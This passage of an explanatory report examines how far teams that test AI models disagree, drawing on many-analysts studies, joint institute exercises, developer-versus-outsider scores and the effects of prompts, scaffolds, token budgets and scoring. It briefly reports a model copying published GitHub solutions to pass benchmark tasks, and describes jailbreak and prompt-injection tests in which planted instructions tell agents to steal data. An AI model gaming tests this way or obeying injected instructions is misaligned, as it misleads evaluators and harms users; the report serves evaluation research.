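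Breznau and Rinke reply that they wanted to imitate normal research, in which a researcher has a loosely worded hypothesis and data that seem to suit it. They add that the variation remained after they adjusted for the measures each team used. The first point is convincing, but the second is weak, because the simulation had already shown that such an adjustment accounts for little of the variation even when the choices explain all of it. Breznau and Rinke concede that nobody yet knows how much a more precise question would have helped.

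The finance study has better evidence on this, because Menkveld and colleagues deliberately included one precise question. The exchange had marked every trade as either for a client or for a member's own account, so calculating the clients' share of volume is close to simple arithmetic. Precision clearly helped, as the nonstandard error was 1.2 points, compared with 6.7 for the abstract question about efficiency. Still, one team in ten found that the share fell by 3.8% or more a year, and another one in ten found that it fell by 0.1% or less, or rose. Teams still had to decide, for example, whether to count volume in contracts (70% did) or in euros (30%).

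Economists also disagree when they estimate the effect of the same policy. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy report that when 146 teams worked with few constraints, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points.

Vague questions account for a good part of the spread in results, and perhaps most of it in the red-card study. Knowing this is little help to someone who has to rely on a single team. Whether an AI model "could seriously help an attacker" is at least as vague a question as the one about immigration, and a client who asks it will get an answer to whichever interpretation the team chose.

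### Were some of the analyses poor?

Some of the differences between teams certainly came from mistakes. An outside agency tried to reproduce the finance teams' results from their code, and most of the code reproduced them either almost perfectly or hardly at all. Breznau and colleagues found coding mistakes when they checked the immigration teams' work, and some teams changed their conclusions as a result. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) attribute part of the spread in such studies to pitfalls that analysts could avoid.

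If poor work were the main cause of the disagreement, good analyses would agree with each other, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the finance study, a rating from expert reviewers that was one standard deviation higher was associated with a 33% smaller nonstandard error, and code that was one standard deviation more reproducible was associated with a 25% smaller one. The teams' credentials made almost no difference overall. Teams with a publication in a top journal disagreed more, while teams with a senior academic disagreed less.

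*Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that in the red-card study, too, analyses that other researchers had more confidence in gave more similar results. But Gould and colleagues found no strong link between reviewers' ratings of an analysis and how far its estimate was from the average. Aczel and colleagues found that agreement did not clearly vary with analysts' ratings of their own expertise, and that it was somewhat higher among analyses that reviewers rated as medium quality than among those they rated highly.

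The finance ratings may overstate the effect of quality. Reviewers read whole papers, including the results, and could have marked a paper down because its answer looked absurd. This is less of a concern for the reproducibility score, which depends on whether the code produces the reported numbers. The coordinators' conclusion also depended on their method. In an earlier version, *Non-Standard Errors*, they reported that the spread varied "only weakly" with reproducibility and reviewers' ratings. They later switched to statistics that extreme outliers can't distort, and found a much stronger relationship.

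Even taken at face value, a 33% reduction leaves most of the spread. Excluding bad analyses would remove the strangest answers, but competent teams would still disagree.

Researchers might also lean towards the answer they prefer. Breznau and colleagues found that prior beliefs barely predicted the immigration results. Borjas and Breznau, however, reanalysed the same 71 teams in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) and reported that teams in favour of immigration tended to find more positive effects of immigration on support for social policies, and teams against it more negative ones. Auspurg and Brüderl traced this result to a coding error that had dropped 80 data points from four teams, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026). With the error corrected, the link was no longer statistically significant, so for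 now the data are poor evidence that ideology drove the spread.

### What feedback did to the spread

The finance teams worked in secret at first and then had three chances to revise. They received comments from two anonymous reviewers, then saw anonymised copies of the five papers that reviewers had rated highest. Finally, they could submit any estimate they now believed, even one they couldn't program themselves.

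Over the whole process, the average nonstandard error fell by 47%, from 7.2 to 3.8 points, and the range covering the middle 80% of estimates shrank by 68%. Each round seemed to contribute, but the effects of individual rounds were mostly too uncertain to tell apart. The median estimates hardly changed, so the spread narrowed because outlying teams moved towards the middle.

The immigration teams could revise their work after seeing each other's results, but none did so voluntarily. They probably responded differently from the finance teams because the finance teams got specific criticism and a deadline for a new submission, while the immigration teams were only allowed to revise. Because the finance teams had all read the same five papers, they could have copied the same mistake, so their final agreement is weaker evidence than if they had agreed at the start.

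### What carries over to AI testing

An AI assessment involves the same kind of work. Once the model has produced its outputs, a team has to grade the answers, decide what to do with runs that crashed, choose a statistic and reach a verdict. The many-analysts studies are direct evidence that competent people do such work differently without expecting to, and that error bars don't capture these differences. AI agents also diverge when they analyse a shared dataset.

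How much disagreement the analysis adds will depend on the test. When a program can check each answer against a key, the teams have little left to decide. The American and Singaporean institutes' scores on school maths problems were 0.2 points apart once they had fixed their code. Judging whether a transcript shows dangerous help is more like the question about market efficiency, because each team has to define the terms before it can count anything.

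The ratio of the nonstandard error to the standard error doesn't carry over to tests of a different size. With ten times as many questions, the standard error would fall to about a third and the ratio would roughly triple, even if the teams disagreed by the same amount. The nonstandard error in points is therefore more useful to an AI tester, preferably measured on the same kind of test.

These studies also leave out data collection. AI testers produce their own data, so two teams can get very different outputs from the same model, and their assessments could differ much more than if they had only analysed the same data. One could measure the two sources of disagreement separately by giving several teams the same transcripts to analyse, and then having each team produce and analyse its own.

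Control over the data also has an advantage, because two AI teams that disagree can run each other's set-up the following week, provided they still have access to the same version of the model. The immigration teams could not collect another 30 years of surveys to settle their disagreement.

The incentives also differ. Researchers in the immigration and finance studies earned co-authorship whatever they found. An AI company that tests its own model would usually prefer a reassuring answer, and an outside tester may want to be invited back. Menkveld and colleagues suspect that results in published finance papers vary less than their teams' results did, because journals review papers more heavily. They also warn that authors who choose their methods to get a desired result can narrow the spread of results while biasing them. If several AI assessors with the same client agree closely, such bias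 could be the reason.

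## How far apart are teams that test the same AI model?

The closest that AI testers have come to a reactor exercise is still the three institutes' pilot with Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024.

### The 2024 pilot

The table shows the scores, in per cent, that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published, with the standard deviation between the three teams. Singapore gave no error bars.

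| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after the teams shared code and logs | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 4.7 |

The error bars on GSM8K match one standard error for its 1,319 questions. In the first results, the standard deviation between teams was about six times these error bars. After the teams fixed problems with answer extraction and output limits, it was less than twice the error bars, so debugging removed about 93% of the variance between teams. On SQuAD 2.0, the standard deviation between teams was more than ten times the error bars. Three scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these gaps are too large for that to matter much.

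After the fix, the British score on GSM8K was still about 1.5 points below the other two. The American and Singaporean institutes showed the model the same eight worked examples before each question, and the British institute apparently used different ones. This may explain the gap, though nobody seems to have checked.

The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0 to see what would happen, so the 4.7-point spread might have been different if each team had done what it thought best. The American team's extra effort doesn't explain the whole spread. Singapore and the UK both gave basic instructions and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, yet their scores were 4.2 points apart. Singapore included four worked examples and the UK included none.

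The pilot is a fair comparison of teams, but it is small, and the weekly meetings probably made the teams' results more similar than those of teams that had no contact. The model it tested, Llama 3.1, dates from July 2024, and the institutes acknowledged at the time that both tests were probably too easy for such models. The gap in points could differ for teams that test a current model on a hard task.

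### Two institutes, three models and twelve office tasks

A better comparison appeared in June 2026. The Singapore and Korean institutes each tested the same three AI agents on the same twelve everyday tasks to see whether the agents would leak sensitive information when nobody was attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe one task in which an agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes for that summary mention that the agent's employer is thinking of suing the other company.

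The institutes designed six tasks each and agreed on yes-or-no criteria for every task, some for correctness and some for safety. They used the same judge model and basic agent design, and ran each model ten times on each task. But each institute built its own test software. Singapore's alternated between the agent and a simulated user, while Korea's required the agent to call a tool to ask the user something. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps, and Korea stopped it after 150 messages. Some tools, such as email or a calendar, also behaved differently in the two environments.

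The table pools the published counts for all twelve tasks. (One of Singapore's safety scores for Model A appears in print as 80.0%, but the counts beside it, 242 out of 284, make 85.2%. The table relies on the counts.)

| Model | Correctness criteria met, Singapore | Same, Korea | Safety criteria met, Singapore | Same, Korea | Runs with no failures, Singapore | Same, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
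| A | 83.5% | 86.8% | 86.1% | 85.5% | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| B | 92.5% | 85.0% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| C | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 81.3% | 21.4% | 22.5% |

Both institutes found that Model B was the safest by about ten points. They disagreed about which model did the tasks best. Singapore's results put B first and A last, while Korea's put A first and C last.

Because there are several models, the calculation used for the ammonia store also works here, with models in place of accidents. The analysts' share is about 8% for safety and 85% for correctness. A buyer could therefore have relied on either institute to identify the safest of these agents, but the answer for the most competent would have depended mostly on which institute ran the test.

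Both percentages are very rough because they come from only two teams and three models. The 85% also includes sampling error. Removing that error would lower it to about 77% if an agent's successes on different criteria within a run were unrelated, or to about 40% if they always occurred together.

A seemingly minor rule about unfinished runs had a large effect. On the tasks Korea designed, 17 of Singapore's 180 runs hit the step limit, while none of Korea's did. Singapore left those 17 runs out of its scores. If it had instead counted them as failing every correctness criterion, the harshest option, Model C's correctness would have dropped from 85.1% to 79.4%, Model A would have moved ahead of Model C, and the analysts' share would have fallen from 85% to about 56%. Leaving the runs out is defensible if the limit was too tight, and counting them as failures is defensible if a competent agent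 should have finished in time.

The agreement on safety is also a little weaker than it looks, because the two safety scores cover somewhat different situations. The institutes marked a safety criterion as not applicable when the agent hadn't got far enough to face the risk. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. They did this for about 10% of the safety criteria in Korea's test and 2% in Singapore's.

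Human reviewers checked a tenth of the judge model's decisions. They agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's, but on only 91.9% in Korea's runs of Model B. In one case, an agent had to summarise reports of software problems without revealing secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge model rated the agent's handling of the secrets as safe, while the human reviewer thought the run hadn't tested the agent's ability to remove them.

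This is the fairest comparison of AI testers so far, and unlike the pilot, it concerns a safety property. But the institutes had chosen the hazard, tasks, criteria and judge together. In the reactor exercises, teams that made such choices separately differed much more.

### When developers and outsiders publish different scores

Developers test their own models before release, and outsiders often test them again afterwards. This should provide many comparisons, but the best-known case is a poor comparison.

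In December 2024, OpenAI said its o3 model could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. The following April, the research institute Epoch AI, which had created the test, got about 10%. The journalist Gülen (2025) reported that OpenAI had said its result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could do a great deal of computation on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, so the two organisations disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

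Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computation, or an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch AI used. If the larger set contained the smaller one, the problem sets can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 25% on 180 problems is 45 solutions and Epoch AI's 10% on 290 is only 29. The version of o3 may also have differed. When a similar gap appeared for the smaller o3-mini, Epoch AI wrote, "We lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*).

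This isn't a fair comparison, because the teams may have tested different models on different problems. They also weren't fully independent. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them and can see all but 50 of the solutions. Both scores are now obsolete because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

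In May 2026, the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (CAISI, 2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models that were about two months old, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On CAISI's scale, the odds that Opus 4.6 would solve a given task were about three times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

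Most of this disagreement came from the choice of tests. On six of the nine benchmarks CAISI used, V4 Pro scored within five points of Opus 4.6, and it was ahead on four of those. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, which covered hacking challenges, translating software between programming languages, and abstract puzzles. DeepSeek's report included none of those three.

DeepSeek could not have reported a score on CAISI's programming test, because CAISI built the test and kept it private. DeepSeek may still have chosen the tests it did report because its model did well on them, whereas CAISI committed to its list before it saw the results. A model can also do worse on private tests because public ones have leaked into its training data, in which case CAISI's result is the better guide to new tasks. The published scores don't show how much each explanation contributed.

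On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because CAISI had adopted DeepSeek's recommended settings and ran the test to check that it had set up the model correctly. If the scores hadn't matched, it would presumably have looked for a mistake in its own set-up. The check is sensible, but it means that CAISI's score isn't independent of DeepSeek's.

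The same thing happened in July with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again reproduced the developer's scores on two public tests. CAISI ran its maths benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private programming test the model scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

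These are real disagreements about how good a model is, and they matter to anyone deciding how closely to watch it, but they are nearly useless for measuring how far teams differ on the same test. The most promising exception is SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and the amount of text a model may process. It doesn't give the other evaluators' scores, so its reports don't show how large the gap is.

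### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. When OpenAI tested for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

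Anthropic ran different tests on OpenAI's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful.

Neither company simply declared its own models the winners, which is mildly reassuring. But we can't tell from the exchange how far apart the two teams were, because they never ran the same test. OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. Some of the tests also favoured one side. To test how models handled conflicts between developers and users, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had written to defeat OpenAI's own models, so Claude unsurprisingly resisted them well.

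The exchange exposed a scoring problem. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models at first appeared worse than o3, but they did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. A company that tests only its own models has less reason to look for grading errors that make a competitor look bad.

### How rare a second result is

Two parties rarely report scores for the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results, which covered nearly 50,000 pairs of a model and a benchmark. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs.

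More than one organisation reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark in 181 cases. In 94 of these (52%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. This figure doesn't account for sampling error. On a 30-question maths exam that CAISI uses, for example, two extra right answers would change the score by more than 5%. The organisations may also have run the model differently on purpose.

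Readers usually can't find out why two scores differ. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had published results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length, and the outsiders' records contained about 17% of them.

Some reports appear to agree only because one copied its scores from another. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 had taken some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so a score that appears in five reports may come from one measurement. Only eight of the 40 included any test by an outside party.

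Rerunning another team's test can reveal problems even when both teams meant to run it the same way. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran 14 public benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs used entirely different examples despite following the same instructions. On another, the official record for one model contained only empty answers, all marked wrong, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. They also cite an older case in which Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a general knowledge test with one set of testing software and 48.8 with another.

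The existing comparisons are not a random sample of testers or models. The institutes belong to a network that aims to align its members' methods, which probably makes their results more alike. Large disagreements between outside testers and developers, however, are more likely to be reported than matching scores. These biases work in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether a typical pair of AI testers would agree more or less than the pairs compared here.

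Most of the comparisons also measure what a model can do. The Singapore and Korean institutes tested how agents handle data, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested how models behave under pressure. None of these comparisons had two teams estimate how likely a model was to cause harm or how bad the harm would be. Even the test results that would feed into such estimates often come from only one team. Z.ai published nothing about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's figures on those subjects could not be compared with the developer's.

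## Which testing choices change the result?

When two organisations publish different scores for a model, their tests usually differ in several settings, so nobody can tell which setting mattered. A single team can find out by changing one setting at a time, but two sets of such experiments seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. In the 2025 joint exercise, the third by members of the international network of institutes, changes to prompts and tools had no significant effect.

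Both results can be right, because the experimenters changed different things, by different amounts, on models of different strength.

### Two kinds of sampling noise

A tester who sees a difference between two settings first has to rule out chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives new answers when it gets the same question again. Data noise arises because the test contains one set of questions and could have contained another. For a single answer to a randomly chosen question, the two variances add up:

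total variance = variance of the model's average score across questions + average variance of its answers to one question

Suppose two models each score 50% on 100 questions. The first always solves the same 50 and fails the rest, while the second has a 50% chance of solving each one. After one run, the standard error is 5 points for both. Averaging 25 runs lowers the second model's standard error to 1 point, but the first model's stays at 5, because rerunning the same questions gives no information about how it would do on others.

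Whether prediction noise or data noise is larger depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. On a code-reasoning test, Wang found that most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Lowering the temperature therefore makes scores more repeatable, but no better as a guide to how the model would do on new questions.

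The effect of a testing choice stays the same however often a team repeats its own test, so it is neither kind of noise. Wang counts variation from prompt wording as prediction noise, which makes sense if a tester draws prompts at random. But a team that uses the same prompt throughout never observes that variation.

### How the joint exercise separated the effects

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on leaks and fraud. In the cybersecurity part, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models, called E and F. Each model worked as an agent on hacking puzzles, in which it had to find a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from Cybench, which has 40 of professional difficulty, and Intercode, which has 79 that proved much easier.

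In the standard set-up, each model tried every puzzle ten times at a temperature of 0.7. It could run Bash commands and Python programs, and had a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

To separate the effects, they used HiBayES, a statistical framework from the British institute. The version that fitted best models the number of successes on each puzzle, with the chance of success depending on a sum of terms, roughly:

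log-odds of success = overall level + benchmark + puzzle + model + temperature + token budget + tools + prompt + (model × temperature)

The last term allows temperature to affect the two models differently. The statistical model is hierarchical because it treats the puzzles as members of a benchmark. If the results for one puzzle are noisy, the analysis pulls that puzzle's estimate towards the benchmark average. HiBayES gives a 95% interval for each effect. This is similar to the earlier split of the ammonia-store estimates into variance components, except that here each setting has its own term.

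### The task set

The choice of benchmark mattered most. The models solved about 8–10% of Cybench and, depending on the model and prompt, 51–68% of Intercode. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compares agents across many benchmarks, similarly attributes 75% of the variance in scores to differences between benchmarks.

Hard tests produce low scores, and when two teams report different benchmarks, readers can see that difference. The scores can mislead when someone treats them as a measure of overall ability. A team that used only Cybench might conclude that these models can barely hack, while a team that used only Intercode might conclude that they can solve most beginners' puzzles.

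A benchmark's tasks can change even when its name stays the same. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 programming tasks in the benchmark's first version. In one task, the instructions implied that a program should report an app as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". No model had solved the old version of this task, but all five systems that tried it succeeded once the instructions mentioned the required format.

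### Prompt and temperature

Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, using different prompts and temperatures. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the settings the same.

In the joint exercise, the institutes tried two prompts with extra guidance on reasoning. The table shows the average scores on Intercode.

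| Model | Standard prompt | First variation | Second variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| F | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |

HiBayES found no significant effect of the prompt, but three of the four changes in score were drops of about 5 or 6 points. In the noisiest of these conditions, single-run scores had a standard deviation of 4.5 to 5.5 points, which implies a standard error of 1.4 to 1.7 points for an average over ten runs. The new prompts therefore probably did lower the scores on these particular puzzles. HiBayES may not have detected this because it estimated a single prompt effect for both AI models and both benchmarks, and the scores on Cybench hardly changed.

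Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered the average Intercode score of one of the two models by about 39% in relative terms, while the other model's score changed little. The likely reason is that the institutes had restricted the second model to the 64 most likely tokens at each step, and within those to the ones that made up 95% of the probability. The first model had no such restriction, so a higher temperature made odd outputs more likely. Two teams could therefore report the same temperature but test the model with quite different amounts of randomness.

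In the part of the exercise on leaks and fraud, the Korean institute varied another model's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in how safely it behaved.

### Token budget

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and the gains had levelled off before 1 million. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it often kept repeating a plan that had already failed, so extra tokens mostly led to more repetition. Model F tended to stop long before it reached the limit.

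Stronger models make better use of a large token budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the longest hacking tasks that models could solve 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the apparent trend in progress over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

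These results don't contradict the joint exercise, because the institutes had doubled the token budget for two models that were already stuck, while the later study multiplied it by 20 for models that could use it. Two teams that tested a current model with such different budgets could differ sevenfold in their estimates of the length of task it can manage. Extra tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, perhaps because a model can't check medical advice in the way it can run a program.

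### Scaffold

Epoch AI's figures of 11 and 15 points come from models that had plenty of room to improve on SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026, the best models scored 95% to 97% with the same scaffold, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A better scaffold could add at most 5 points to those scores, although a bad one could still lower them by 11.

In a newer measurement, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, each with the same three scaffolds. One scaffold offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files.

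| Model | Scores on all 642 tasks | Gap between best and worst scaffold | Hard tasks solved, out of 51 | Gap on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6–96.6% | 0.9 points | 43–44 | 2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0–97.7% | 1.7 points | 41–45 | 8 points |
| Inkling | 84.1–91.6% | 7.5 points | 21–32 | 22 points |

Most tasks in the full set are easy enough for the two strong models to pass with any reasonable scaffold, so the scaffold appears to matter little there. The gaps between scaffolds are larger on the 51 hard tasks, but with so few tasks, a gap of one or two could easily be chance.

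By Dan and colleagues' figures, the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for only 0.65% of the variance in whether a single attempt succeeds. Most of that variance comes from the tasks and from individual runs, which largely average out over 642 tasks, so the scaffold accounts for more of the variance among the nine average scores, about 20%. This measure is similar to the analysts' share, with scaffolds in place of teams, and *MedicalHarness* (2026) proposes a similar "harness share" (harness is another word for scaffold). Without Inkling, which is much weaker than the other two models, the scaffold's share rises to about two-thirds, but the remaining scores are so close together that much of their variation could be sampling error.

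Epoch AI thinks scaffolds matter more for weaker models, and Inkling fits this pattern. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a larger comparison of ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, found mixed evidence. On one measure of success, models with lower average scores varied more between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). On another, the rate of fully correct solutions, there was hardly any relationship (+0.16).

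For someone choosing between models, a change in the ranking matters more than a change in the scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the order of the same models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well they use websites. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web ran from almost 0 to 0.58. The study's intervals are wide because most of its benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds.

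Hardy and colleagues also calculated that, with the same scaffolds and infinitely many tasks, the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The ranking of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, was already reliable (at least 0.93) on every benchmark they examined in this way. So a buyer who will use the same scaffold as the tester can rely on the results much more than a regulator who wants to know what the model itself can do.

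Small experiments can exaggerate the effect of testing choices. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that switching scaffolds changed one model's score on a customer-service test by 27 points. The test had only 15 tasks, so that was a difference of four tasks, and repeating the test with the same settings could change the score by about two tasks.

### Why the joint exercise found so little

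The institutes' changes to the tools were much milder than a change of scaffold, which can alter the instructions, the tools and the agent's memory all at once. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python, they left Python itself on the machine, and the agents started it from the Bash command line. On Intercode, this workaround increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, but the success rate fell only slightly.

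The scores on Cybench were also close to zero, where the same improvement adds fewer percentage points than it would in the middle of the scale. Suppose a better set-up doubles the odds that a model solves a task. A model that solved half the tasks would then solve 67%, but one that solved 8% would reach only 15%, and one that solved 97% would reach 98.5%. HiBayES allows for this because it works with odds, but it can't make up for a lack of data. A score of 8% on Cybench is about three of 40 tasks, which is very little to estimate an effect from.

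Intercode scores were in the middle of the scale, where effects should be easiest to see. But many of its puzzles were either fairly easy for both models or affected by faults in the test environment. An automated reading of the transcripts flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard puzzles. Some of these could be solved without internet access, but a new prompt couldn't help with those that needed it.

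The limitations Seah and colleagues list include wide confidence intervals and the small number of models and variations, and they warn that larger changes to prompts or tools might matter. Their result is good evidence that small changes to a working set-up didn't greatly change these two models' scores, but it is much weaker evidence about differences between teams, because independent teams seldom differ in only one small setting.

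### Hosting provider and computing resources

A team that tests an open-weight model often pays another company to run it. Epoch AI ran several models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and found that results differed between providers for every model. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing. One ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so performance was the same on low, medium and high. Newer models were affected more, and those are the ones testers most want to assess quickly.

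Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation for open-weight models. In this experiment, however, it counted failed connections as wrong answers after up to three retries, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores. Part of the variation between providers therefore comes from this scoring rule, and a careful team could remove that part.

The software interface that testers use to connect to the provider can also change the result. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and a widely used standard one. OpenAI reported that its newer interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

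For agents, the test machine also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the score was 6 points higher without resource limits than with strict ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but didn't clearly change the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agents began to succeed with methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only about 1.5 points.

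Internet access can have a larger effect. On the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked the site, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks is about 16% of the whole test.

### Number of attempts

On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. If Model F solved those 45 puzzles half the time on average, its score would be about 28 points higher when at least one success in ten attempts counts as a solve than when results are averaged over attempts. No change of prompt or tool in the exercise raised the score by that much.

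An attacker who can try ten times without being noticed needs only one success, while a company that relies on an agent for routine work cares about its average success rate. Teams have to say whether they counted any success across repeated attempts or averaged the results.

Running each task more times also reduces noise, up to a point. In the joint exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

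### Scoring

A program could mark the hacking puzzles, but deciding whether an agent had behaved safely took judgement. In the second part of the exercise, led by Singapore, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page contained instructions to steal data, or the agent could leak something by accident. Two judge models and human raters each marked the agents' behaviour as a pass or a fail.

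In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the larger judge model disagreed with the human raters on an average of about 23% of tasks, and the smaller one on about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for the smaller. The judges were usually more lenient than the human raters. For example, when an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, the human raters counted partial compliance as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

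Disagreement on 23% of tasks may change the overall pass rate by less than 23 points, because strict and lenient mistakes can cancel out. In the worst case, though, the error would be as large as the gap between the two agents, which passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks.

The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Raters disagreed about whether it is harmful to unblock a website, or to send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's name. Some raters chose pass or fail even in doubtful cases, while others preferred "not applicable". Seah and colleagues excluded the "not applicable" cases when they compared humans with judges. Since these were often the hardest cases, the published rates may understate the disagreement.

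Clearer criteria seem to increase agreement. Human reviewers agreed with the judge model far more often in Singapore and Korea's later test of data leaks, which used specific yes-or-no criteria, although the tasks and models were also different. More raters can make results more reproducible. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated comparisons between models using real ratings of offensive or unsafe text. They found that the usual one to five raters per item were often too few for a reproducible result, and testers often needed more than ten.

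Automatic scoring avoids these arguments only because somebody has already decided what counts as success. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source software to review AI-written changes to their projects. They would have rejected many of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Two teams that use those tests may agree closely on a score that overstates how much of the work is good enough to use.

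## How far do assessors disagree about the risk after the tests are done?

Assessors who accept the same test score can still disagree about who might misuse the model, whether it might cause harm on its own, how likely each step toward harm is, how bad the outcome would be, and how much risk is acceptable.

### How small differences multiply

Suppose three assessors agree on how well a model writes malicious software. They want to know how likely a criminal group is to cripple a company's computers with the model's help. An attempt must pass four stages, and each assessor estimates the chance of passing each stage, assuming the group has passed the earlier ones.

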